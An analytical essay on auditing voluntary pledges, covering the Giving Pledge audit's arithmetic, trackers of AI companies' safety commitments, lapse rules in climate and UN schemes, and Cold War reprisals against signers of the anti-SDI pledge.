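Their figures for the others don't add up. The web summary, the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15*, lists eight who fulfilled the pledge and "the remaining 13", which leaves out one of the 22. Nonprofit Quarterly explains that the 22nd signer lost the fortune before death for reasons other than charity. The full report has the same gap and does not explain it. The summary separately mentions Chuck Feeney, the co-founder of Duty Free Shoppers, as the only one to give away his entire fortune, but he is already counted among the eight in both the full report and the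 list of names in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025).

The audit puts the combined wealth at death of all 22 deceased signers at $43.4 billion, but that of the 14 of them who signed in 2010 at $59 billion. This discrepancy is also unresolved.

The formula for deceased signers also counts bequests twice in the denominator. Collins and colleagues divide all giving, including bequests, by final net worth plus all giving, but final net worth already includes money left to charity in a will. Someone who gave nothing while alive and left 80% of her fortune to charity would score 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, and fail. The denominator should be final net worth plus only the gifts made before death.

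The auditors don't seem to have applied their formula consistently either. They put the hotel owner Barron Hilton at 77%, with $3.6 billion given and a final net worth of $4.5 billion, but their formula would give him 44%, a fail. Counting the bequest once gives about 62%, using their figures of $1 billion given in life and $2.4 billion by will (which add up to $3.4 billion, not $3.6 billion). So he probably did keep the pledge, though not for the reason given. They do seem to have used the formula for David Rockefeller, putting him at 34%. Counting his bequest once raises that to 40%, still short of half.

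The other three failures that the audit profiles are so far below half that the correction wouldn't change their result. The error could matter for the nine failures the audit doesn't profile if any of those signers left most of their money by will. Some estates are also unsettled. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018 worth $20 billion, and it may take years to learn whether his sister, who controls the estate, will give away enough to meet his promise.

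The successes also need careful interpretation. The oilman T. Boone Pickens gave away about $1 billion and died worth $500 million, so he scores 67%. He had been worth $4 billion in 2007, and if he had lost none of it, the same gifts would have earned him 25%. Feeney, the most generous of the eight, was giving his money away before the pledge existed and helped to inspire it, so his record is no evidence that signing changes what people do. People can also give without signing. Lake (2026), in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*, reports that Soros has given away more of his fortune than billionaires who did.

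### The organisers' reply and the auditors' politics

The Giving Pledge told Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, that the audit relied on incomplete data and excluded gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The second complaint is mostly wrong, because the auditors' estimate that the 2010 signers have given $206 billion includes $164 billion given to private foundations. The auditors do object to signers leaving money in foundations for years, but the organisers' rules allow this, so the objection is an argument for a different pledge.

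The first complaint is fair. Donor-advised funds don't have to name their donors, some signers give through private companies that disclose only what they choose to, and others give anonymously. The audit therefore probably understates giving, but for many signers the missing gifts would have to be enormous to change the result. Ken and Elaine Langone, who prefer to give anonymously, have made $371 million in public gifts and are worth $8.9 billion. Their anonymous gifts would need to exceed $8.5 billion for them to have given half.

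Taryn Jensen, who runs the pledge, told Schleifer that many signers have met their commitments or are steadily working toward them. She may be right, but the organisation does not track its signers, so it is badly placed to know. Melinda French Gates was more candid in an interview with Wired, saying that some signers were giving at a "massive scale" and others were trying or weren't ready.

The auditors openly want higher taxes on wealth, and they present the pledge's weak results as a reason to stop relying on billionaires' generosity. This political aim probably explains why they call the pledge "unfulfillable", even though the Arnolds have fulfilled it. It doesn't invalidate their arithmetic, which anyone can redo with the data they published. Chuck Collins, one of the auditors, also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that billionaires were not at fault for their fortunes growing faster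 than their gifts, and that the pledge had been useful in getting them to explain their giving in public.

Scholars of philanthropy have commented more on the pledge's place in society than on the audit's numbers. Hans Peter Schmitz of North Carolina State University, who commented on the report during its preparation, had analysed signers' letters and found that gratitude to society and to family upbringing was a common reason for signing. Aaron Horvath, a sociologist who has studied the pledge, called it a "time capsule" of 2010 and thinks billionaires now feel less need to keep up what they see as a charade of charity. The economist Cowen (2026) welcomed the retreat from the pledge.

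### Who left, and what the list shows

Schleifer's article describes a growing backlash among the billionaires the pledge was meant to attract. It identifies only one signer who left voluntarily without a scandal, although headlines suggested an exodus. That signer, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, joined in 2019, and his letter disappeared from the website in mid-2024. The organisers said his exit was voluntary, and he has never explained it publicly.

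Ellison stayed on the list, but in 2025, about a year after Armstrong left, he wrote on social media that he was "amending" his pledge so that he could also put money into for-profit ventures, which don't count under the rules. Ellison (2010) had written in *Pledge letter* that he intended to give away at least 95% of his wealth, and in February 2026 the website still displayed that letter without any note of a change. Anyone using the list to track his pledge would be checking him against terms he has publicly revised.

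Other signers came off the list after scandals: the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried after his arrest for fraud in December 2022, and the banker Denny Sanford in 2023, after documents from a criminal investigation were released. According to Schleifer, Bankman-Fried removed himself before the organisers could do it. Neither removal had anything to do with whether the man was keeping the pledge. According to a headline beside Lake's article, Sanford gave away $4 billion before he died, so the organisers may have removed someone who kept his promise. The auditors left both men out.

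The official total still included signers who had died, at least in 2019, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Pledge Myths Debunked* counted ten of them. Because the total included them and left out people who withdrew, it can't show attrition. An outsider would need dated copies of the list to notice that Armstrong had ever been on it.

The investor Peter Thiel, who never signed, told Schleifer that he had privately encouraged around a dozen signers to leave and that most of those he had spoken to at least regretted signing. One of the signers he encouraged to leave was Elon Musk, who signed in 2012. Thiel says he warned Musk that Gates would give Musk's money to left-wing nonprofits, and that Musk asked whether he was supposed to give it to his children instead (Coacci, 2025, *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*). Schleifer does not report that Musk has left.

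*Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) adds in its headline that "it's working", but there is little evidence for this. Thiel had no part in Armstrong's decision and only congratulated him afterwards. New signers also rose from four in 2024 to 14 in 2025, though this is still far fewer than in the early years.

Public scrutiny of signers' giving doesn't seem to have driven anyone out. Armstrong left a year before the audit. Ellison amended his pledge in the same year that the audit named him among the signers who needed to speed up, but he cited his for-profit work as the reason and has not answered questions about it. John Arnold blames a wider backlash against charitable giving, which fits the timing better than the audit does.

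Scrutiny may instead keep people on the list. Thiel said that leaving the pledge outright feels "very, very dangerous" and that signers feel "blackmailed" into staying. He is hostile to the pledge and was describing other people's feelings, but he has talked to more reluctant signers than most people have. If he is right, some people on the list no longer intend to keep the promise, and nobody will be able to tell which ones until their estates are settled.

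## Trackers of company commitments, and commitments that lapse

AI companies publish safety policies, test results for new models and reports on their own conduct. Since 2023 several groups have used this material to check whether companies kept their safety promises, but most checked only once. Auditors of AI companies have more to work with than auditors of the Giving Pledge, who had to piece together billionaires' gifts from tax returns and news reports.

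### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), protecting model weights from theft, and marking AI-generated images and audio so people could recognise them. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

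*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an exact excerpt from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, becomes three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company's score is the share of questions answered yes.

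The researchers counted only what each company had published itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately answered all 480 questions (30 for each of 16 companies), giving a source and a quotation for each answer, and the whole team settled disagreements by discussion. They published every score with its justification, so a company could identify the exact sentence it disputed.

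These rules are fairly lenient, since any company can raise its score by publishing more. But a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it took action but did not disclose it, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company with excellent security and good reasons not to describe it would look the same as one with no security. The Open Government Partnership's separate grade for missing evidence would have distinguished these cases.

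Companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
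| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The top score of 92% is misleading. Half of the companies did not make models that produce images or audio, but the researchers still gave them full credit for marking such content. That credit was worth four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points.

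The lowest figure, the average for protecting model weights, is reported inconsistently. The abstract and introduction give it as 17% and list Palantir among 11 companies with a zero. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies with a zero. The tables probably reflect the team's final decision, because the overall mean of 53.3% works out only if Palantir gets those three points.

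The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%, before discussing the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but about half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The team blames much of the disagreement on vague wording, and a promise such as "protecting children" does seem hard to score consistently. Meta got that point for its partnership with child protection groups, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

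Different checkers can also reach different verdicts on the same promise. A year after the first commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported a complaint by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded flaws in its models, although the commitments covered them. A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment. OpenAI may have widened the bounty in the second half of 2024, or Stein-Perlman may have applied a stricter standard.

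None of this shows whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed second. The researchers suspect that the early signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Their study, like the Leuven study of the Elsevier boycott, did not compare signers' conduct before and after signing.

### A promise with a deadline

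At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks from their most advanced models. Unlike the White House commitments, this promise had a due date, the next summit in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published a Seoul Commitment Tracker that graded all 16 companies when the date came. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. No company scored higher than Anthropic's B-, and six got an F.

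*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides the ten failures into four companies that partly complied and six that fell short. The six seem to be the companies that had published no policy. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that ten of the 16 companies had published policies by around that time. The other six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

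The Midas Project's grades combine two judgements that a reader might want separately, whether a company kept its promises and how good its policies are. Six companies did everything they had promised, yet none got higher than a B-, because the project found their risk thresholds vague and incomplete. That criticism may be fair, but a reader who sees only a single letter could wrongly conclude that a company with a weak policy had broken its promises.

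AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's own site, goes further by grading companies against a list of what he thinks they should do, so a company can score badly there without ever having promised anything. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a rebuilt version of the site, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing.

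That seems right for companies. A rough number gets a journalist's attention, and the company can publish a rebuttal the same day.

### Asking companies to report on themselves

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, which contains eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content in elections. A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy nonprofit, reviewed their progress in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The review relied on what the companies said about their own conduct.

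The companies could report in reply to Senator Mark Warner's letter in May 2024, in updates on the accord's website in September, and in reply to the Brennan Center's request in December. The reviewers rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or reported, and accepted the companies' accounts without checking them. On average, the reports addressed only 66.4% of the commitments.

The number of replies seems to have depended partly on who asked. About 23 of the 27 companies answered the senator, but only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Some may have been tired of the subject by December, but a senator on the committee that oversees intelligence is also harder to ignore than a nonprofit. The organiser of a pledge for researchers would have even less standing than the Brennan Center.

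The reviewers avoided one mistake in the White House study by marking commitments as not applicable when they were irrelevant to a company's business. Arm, which designs processors, was exempt from four of the eight. But the reviewers marked commitments as not met when a company didn't respond. Adobe didn't answer the December request, and the Brennan Center's table of evidence lists "Commitment not met" eight times for that round, though Adobe had already told the senator about several of its efforts.

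The reviewers corrected for this by keeping each company's best rating from the three rounds, which left Adobe with four commitments met, three partly met and one not met. But a company that described good work in May and abandoned it by December would keep the credit. The correction also doesn't help a company that never replied to anyone, whose failing ratings would be based entirely on its silence.

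### Which trackers lasted

| Tracker | Who ran it, and on what money | Latest sign of updating |
|---|---|---|
| White House study | University researchers, one on a Stanford fellowship | Evidence ends in December 2024 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project, on donations | Results of February 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman alone, unfunded at its launch | Newsletter issue of September 2025 |
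| Elections Accord review | Brennan Center, a nonprofit | Single report of February 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | New edition in July 2026 |

The White House study and the Elections Accord review were intended as single reports, though Wang and colleagues released their search scripts and sources so that another team could repeat the work. The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders. This protects its independence but rules out some of the potential donors with the most money and interest in the subject. AI Lab Watch depended on the spare energy of one person, Stein-Perlman, and by the middle of 2026 his newsletter of the same name had published nothing for about nine months.

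The only tracker that has clearly lasted is run by the Future of Life Institute, which has dozens of staff. Outside reviewers grade AI companies for it at intervals. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that few grades in the December 2025 edition were above a C. For the next edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents, and five of the nine companies also filled in a survey.

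Because they repeated the exercise, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. An auditor who read only the current policies would have judged each company against its new, easier promise and might have found it compliant. Larry Ellison's amended pledge poses the same problem for anyone who relies on the Giving Pledge's website.

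The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI and its panel includes researchers who share that concern. Mistral, which got a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt. The objection has some force because Mistral's customers can add safety controls that a review of Mistral's own documents would miss, but Mistral also did not answer the survey.

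### Did any company change its conduct?

A company's response to a tracker is well documented if the company says it acted because of the tracker, or if it promptly changes exactly what the tracker criticised and nothing else explains the change. Most apparent effects of these trackers don't meet either test.

The best example of a tracker catching a change to a company's commitments is a small one. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its White House commitments from the website where it describes its safety practices. They included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias, and Anthropic seems to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its commitments, according to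 People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

Clark's statement directly answered the watchdog's finding, so it counts as a documented response, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic's conduct changed before or after. Anthropic's website now has a page on its voluntary commitments, grouped by subject and last updated in July 2026. Nothing on the page links it to the Midas Project, and Wang and colleagues had already praised an Anthropic page of this kind, so crediting the watchdog with the page would be a guess.

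Other companies have answered with explanations. When Transformer asked Meta why it did not seem to test whether its models could copy themselves, as the White House commitments suggested, a spokesperson said that the company tested for a related ability, autonomous hacking. The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. According to *They asked for regulation*, a Control Plane Labs blog post hostile to OpenAI, the company replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, but admitted that its wording was ambiguous. Getting a company to admit this is useful because the next dispute can start from a clearer text, but it does not show that the company changed its behavior.

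Ten of the 16 companies had published a Seoul policy by around the time the tracker appeared. The Midas Project released its grades after the deadline, so they can't have prompted any policy published on time. The deadline itself and the prospect of meeting ministers in Paris without a policy are likelier causes.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey for its AI Safety Index was already influencing discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more than half now took part, compared with almost none at first. The growth in participation is real, but the claim about internal discussions rests on Tegmark's word, and he has an interest in promoting the index. Meta's climb from sixth place to fourth is even weaker evidence of influence, because xAI's fall from fourth to seventh would by itself have moved Meta up a place.

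Stein-Perlman's case is probably more typical. He published a harsh critique of xAI's new safety framework in 2025 and reported a week later that the company hadn't replied.

Companies can also put legal pressure on the groups that monitor them. Landymore reported for Futurism that OpenAI had a subpoena served on Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, at his home. According to Johnston, it asked for the name of every former employee his group had spoken to and what they had said. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, a lawyer for OpenAI says the company wanted to expose who was funding its critics. The dispute concerned OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit business, and the demands Johnston described do not mention the Seoul tracker, so they are not evidence that OpenAI was reacting to bad grades. Still,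 someone may later ask for the names of former employees who talk to a watchdog.

### Promises that expire

None of the AI trackers makes a company lose its place on a list by doing nothing. Two older schemes for companies do.

The Science Based Targets initiative checks companies' plans to cut greenhouse gas emissions against what climate science requires. A company can commit to setting a target and then has 24 months to submit one for approval. For a while, a company could be known as "committed" without having done much. In March 2024 the initiative began publicly marking overdue commitments as removed. It applied this label to 239 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart.

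This rule is easy to apply because the initiative only has to check whether a target has arrived by the deadline and, if not, change the entry. The label covers only the promise to submit a target, so it is not evidence that a company's emissions have risen or that it has given up on cutting them. Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart already had approved near-term targets and lost only their commitments to set long-term ones, a distinction that is easy to miss in a headline about companies being removed from a climate list.

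The UN Global Compact, founded in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report every year on what they have done. A company that misses its report first appears on the Compact's website as "non-communicating". If the company still doesn't report, the Compact expels it, as it has done with thousands of others. The middle stage is sensible because it gives a company that forgot or changed its contact person a public but reversible warning.

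The Compact doesn't judge whether the reports are true or whether the conduct they describe is good, so a large company with a bad record can stay for decades if it keeps reporting. The companies it expels are those that stopped reporting, which aren't necessarily the worst. Andreas Rasche and colleagues found that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to be expelled than large or publicly traded ones, perhaps because they had nobody to write the report.

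Membership may not mean much either. The political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared members of the Compact with non-members among nearly 3,000 American firms between 2000 and 2010. Members did worse on the costly and fundamental measures of conduct and improved only on more superficial ones. The study wasn't an experiment, and firms with problems may have had more reason to join, but it suggests that requiring members to report keeps a list current without improving their conduct.

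### From companies to people

The White House researchers justified their evidence rule by pointing out that companies decide for themselves what to publish. Researchers at AI companies often don't have that choice. An employee who promised to oppose the release of untested models may have argued against one internally, but a confidentiality agreement may stop her from saying so publicly. A tracker that gave her a zero for having no public evidence would penalise her for keeping that agreement.

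Companies also have staff who can respond to criticism. Meta explained its testing to a reporter, Mistral sent a statement about its grade, and Anthropic's co-founder replied to the Midas Project. An individual may learn of a critical entry only when a friend or prospective employer mentions it, and replying in public may get them into trouble at work. A tracker of individuals would therefore have even more reason to send people a draft before publishing, as the Open Government Partnership does with governments.

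Public criticism also affects individuals differently from companies. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Why OpenAI is trying to silence its critics*, Johnston discussed applying animal-rights campaigners' tactics to AI companies. Such pressure suits a target that is much larger than its critics and can hire lawyers, but directed at a junior researcher it would look a lot like harassment. An F for Samsung is one bad story among thousands about the company, while an F for a named postdoctoral researcher could be the first search result for her name and remain there after she has left the field. Ranking signers against each other would add to the harm without showing whether any of them kept a promise.

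People also change jobs, and a promise that fits a university post may make no sense at a start-up or a government agency. Scale is another difficulty. Four researchers could discuss the 117 answers on which their two scorers disagreed, but scoring one question for each of the 5,218 signers of the 2018 weapons pledge would produce about 1,270 disputes about individual people at the same rate of disagreement.

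A few signers are in a position similar to a company's. When the chief executive of an AI company makes a personal promise about what it will build, the company's conduct is good evidence of whether he kept it. He also has a press office. It seems reasonable to judge him by roughly the standards that the Midas Project applies to his company, and to judge a staff engineer on the same list much more gently.

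Much of the method for tracking companies also works for individuals. A tracker could take its questions word for word from the pledge, have two people answer each one separately, publish the quotation that supports each answer, and leave out promises that don't apply to a signer's work.

Lapse rules would probably transfer to individuals better than grades, because marking an entry as lapsed doesn't accuse the signer of anything. The organiser doesn't need to know about the signer's job, and the signer can renew without revealing anything. Giving What We Can already uses a rule of this kind for recurring donations that members enter themselves. But people have more innocent reasons than companies for not renewing, including illness, parental leave and a dead email address, so "not renewed since 2027" would be a fairer label than "removed" or "expelled". Renewal would also show very little,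 because a signer bound by confidentiality could reaffirm her promise every year and readers would learn only that she still wanted her name on the list, not what she had done at work.

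## When lists of names were used against the people on them

Anyone can read a public list of signers, including the people who control the signers' grants, jobs and security clearances. In the mid-1980s thousands of American scientists publicly refused to take money for a missile defence programme. The Pentagon also paid for much of their other research, and some of its officials threatened to stop funding critics.

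### A promise not to take "Star Wars" money

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to devise a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Its office soon offered research grants to universities and small businesses. *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of *Science for the People*, a magazine that campaigned against military uses of science, reports that SDI funding for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, adjusted for inflation.

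In 1985 Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, young physicists at Cornell, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman of the University of Illinois began collecting signatures against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The two groups later merged their petitions. The American Physical Society reproduces a shortened version of the text. It calls SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", and its signers "pledge neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Physics Today printed the earlier Cornell version in July 1985, and its pledge had exactly the same wording. An auditor could therefore have held early and late signers to the same terms.

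This personal pledge is clear by the standards of most AI texts, because it names an act and a single funder. It has no end date, though it would presumably lapse with the programme, and it leaves signers free to take other military money. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona whose work the Air Force had supported, told Science for the People that he could have drawn "a fine line" between Air Force and Star Wars money. He refused both, which was more than the pledge required.

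By 13 May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* put the total at nearly 7,000 that October, and Science for the People put it at more than 7,000 in early 1988. Most signers had therefore signed in the first year. They included 57% of the faculty at the country's 20 top-rated physics departments.

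Reports from the time give totals but little detail on how the organisers checked or stored signatures. The organisers must have recorded more than names, since they could give the share of signers in each department and separate professors from students. Some names are still easy to find. A New Zealand university's website still lists the eight Berkeley computer scientists who signed their own refusal, *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985).

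### Why laboratory staff signed a letter instead

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories received an open letter instead of the pledge. It asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and more than 2,100 people from over 130 laboratories signed it. Pierre Hohenberg, a Bell Labs physicist who helped start the letter, explained that most laboratory staff never had to apply for funds, so a promise not to solicit them would mean nothing. He said a promise not to work on SDI would be "the same as saying you want to quit your job."

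For people whose employers chose their projects, the organisers therefore replaced the personal pledge with a call for others to act. They also opened their letter to former staff, who had less to lose. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 similarly asked the US government to act and made no pledge themselves.

The change made signing safer but left nothing for an auditor to check. A laboratory physicist could sign the letter and still work on a laser for SDI without breaking her word. She might even have been the signer Congress most needed to hear from, because she knew the programme from the inside.

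### Hicks and the critics' grants

Donald Hicks became the Pentagon's head of research in 1985, after 24 years at the aircraft manufacturer Northrop. At his confirmation hearing that July, he said he was not keen to see the department's money go to places where someone was "outspoken in his rejection of department aims", even for basic research. Although the exchange did not mention the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), many people took the remark as a warning that only SDI supporters should apply for grants, according to Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies*.

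The following April, a reporter for Science asked Hicks whether he really meant that only people who agreed with the department's policies should get its money. "Absolutely," he replied. Professors were free to make statements, he said, and "I'm also free not to give the money." He was mainly annoyed with computer scientists who depended on Pentagon grants and doubted that anyone could write the software for SDI.

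Hicks also described the limits of his threat. He said there was no edict or regulation, and noted that the Pentagon funded a large amount of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) despite opposition there. He probably wouldn't stand in the way of a critic whose work was vital, but he saw no reason to make life easier for one who was "not vital". Under that rule, a young professor whose project another laboratory could take over had much more to fear than a Nobel laureate.

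A White House official quickly called Hicks "a loose cannon", and Senator William Proxmire demanded his resignation. Sidney Drell, president of the American Physical Society, found the idea of a loyalty test "chilling" because the department controlled about three quarters of the government's research and development money. In June Hicks wrote to Science that the department applied no political "litmus tests" to grant applicants. He added that he was still not enthusiastic about using defence money to subsidise outspoken critics, but said this was his personal view.

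Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to Proxmire that he, like Hicks, saw "significant ethical considerations" for people who took the department's money and attacked it. Hicks soon announced that he would resign, though probably not only because of the row. He had also been fighting with a colleague over responsibilities, and Weinberger had just told him that a new post he wanted would go to someone else.

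Physics Today's account of the affair does not mention any scientist who lost a grant because of it. Hicks had threatened critics in general and never said he would use the list of signers. Still, the list would have made his threat easier to carry out, because it gave the names of thousands of critics, sorted by department.

### Other threats, and how they ended

The pledge had already prompted one order that was closer to a blacklist. In 1985 Colonel Paul Theuer ran an Army construction research laboratory at the University of Illinois, where the pledge had strong support. According to Science for the People, he told his staff to end all projects and official relationships with scientists who had distanced themselves from the Star Wars programme. The order would have ended scientists' work on construction because of their views on missile defence. Theuer withdrew it after heavy criticism,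 saying he had relied on "incomplete" newspaper reports.

The case that comes closest to a list of names being used against the people on it dates from 1968. Several mathematics professors with military research contracts signed an advertisement in a professional newsletter urging colleagues not to do research that contributed to the Vietnam War. The military branches funding them then wrote that they were considering ending the contracts. In one letter, the Army suggested that the professor must be in an uncomfortable position and that a "mutually acceptable decision" to part would spare him embarrassment. Other scientists protested, and the military renewed the contracts.

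Somebody must have compared the names under the advertisement with those on the contracts. One person can do this in an afternoon if the list is short, or in seconds with today's searchable lists.

Science for the People collected several more cases, some from Jeffrey Schevitz's studies of scientists who worked for military contractors during the Vietnam War.

| Who | How officials or employers learned of the criticism | What they did | Outcome |
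|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics professors, 1968 | Signed advertisement | Threatened to end research contracts | Military renewed the contracts after protests |
| Scientist at the Stanford Research Institute | Name on a student leaflet | President's office warned him | Not reported |
| Researcher at the same institute | Speech at a staff meeting | Security officers questioned him | Institute dismissed him |
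| Kenneth Cook, Air Force weapons analyst, 1960s | Confidential letter that reached his commander | Removed his security clearance | Air Force dismissed him, and he sued |
| Critics of SDI at Illinois, 1985 | Newspaper reports about the pledge | Ordered an end to joint work | Colonel withdrew the order |

These cases come from one activist magazine, which had reason to choose striking examples, and most of the details rest on its account alone. They are too few to support statistics. But the officials who threatened a group backed down, while the two people who lost their jobs had spoken up alone, as one would expect if colleagues find it easier to defend fifty people than one. This is a reason to sign together, and also a reason to worry about a tracker that picks out individual signers for comment, since that removes some of the protection of being in a group.

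Cook's case is a warning for organisers who promise confidentiality. He sent a private letter to a senior Pentagon official claiming that the Air Force exaggerated how well missile defences worked. Although he hadn't signed anything public, his commanding officer had a copy of the letter within three weeks.

Some lists harmed people decades after they had joined the organisations named on them. In the 1980s, a scientist applying for a security clearance had to name every organisation he had ever belonged to, and give a separate, more detailed account of any that appeared on a list of over 300 compiled by the US Attorney General in the 1950s. A physicist could have to explain in 1986 his membership of a group he had joined as a student 30 years earlier. Someone who signs a public AI safety commitment today may accept the risks under the present government, but she can't know who will be reading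 the list in 2056.

### The difficulty of counting reprisals

Gary Marchant, who gathered the cases for Science for the People, thought they were a small fraction of the total. He argued that a threat that works keeps its target quiet, so the public hears mainly about the threats that fail. This is a good reason not to take comfort from how often officials retreated. But the argument would sound just as convincing if there were no hidden threats, so it can't show how many there were.

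Employers can also disguise a reprisal, or have a legitimate reason that looks like one. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, had criticised its part in the arms race for years. An early attempt to remove him failed because scientists and members of Congress defended him. By 1988 the laboratory was trying again, saying it was dissatisfied with his scientific progress. Science for the People treated this as a pretext, citing his outstanding reputation among physicists. It may well have been one, but to be sure, an outsider would need to see his performance reviews and those of colleagues who had kept quiet.

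Enough people signed the SDI pledge that someone could have compared professors who signed with those who didn't in a few large physics departments, looking at how often the Pentagon renewed their other grants before and after 1985. A larger drop in the renewal rate among signers would have been evidence of retaliation, provided that they hadn't also stopped applying for military money. Without such a study, no one can say whether signers lost any grants because of the pledge, beyond those they chose to give up.

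The grants that signers chose to give up were a real cost, even if nobody retaliated. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (Press, 1985), a New Zealand newspaper report, quotes an organiser at Princeton, where 200 people had signed by October 1985, as saying that refusing the money "probably will hurt them". A colleague added that the military was where the money was and that other research funds were getting tight. A tracker should distinguish this cost from retaliation, because a signer who loses SDI money has lost only what she offered to give up, while one who loses an unrelated grant has been punished for speaking.

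### Did fear keep people from signing?

Allan Adler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Science for the People that any scientist trying to get an SDI grant was likely to stop criticising the government's military policy. His opinion was informed and plausible, but he gave no count of people who had stopped. The same is true of Drell's remark that the suggestion of a loyalty test was chilling.

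A poll from the same period allows a rough check on whether fear kept opponents of SDI from signing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling company to interview 549 physicists privately by telephone, chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. By 54% to 29%, they said SDI was a step in the wrong direction. If fear had kept many opponents from signing, the share who signed should have been well below 54%. At the top 20 departments it was 57%, slightly above the poll's figure for physicists in general.

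The comparison has weaknesses. Opposition may have been much higher in the top departments than among physicists elsewhere, in which case some opponents there did hold back. The pledge also demanded more than an opinion, and some who disliked SDI wanted the research to continue. In the poll, 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. Still, there is little sign in these numbers of a strong chilling effect among professors at leading universities. The comparison can't be extended to laboratory staff, because nobody asked them to make the same promise.

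Supporters of SDI may have been more reluctant to give their names. A rival group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, had about 90 signatures in the spring of 1986, only about half of them from physicists. That is very few if more than a quarter of physicists leaned towards the programme. But the committee was new, and people content with a policy have less reason to sign anything. Kogut's explanation was that few physicists wanted to defend space-based defences in public, even if they were interested in the grants.

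### Pressure on the people who had not signed

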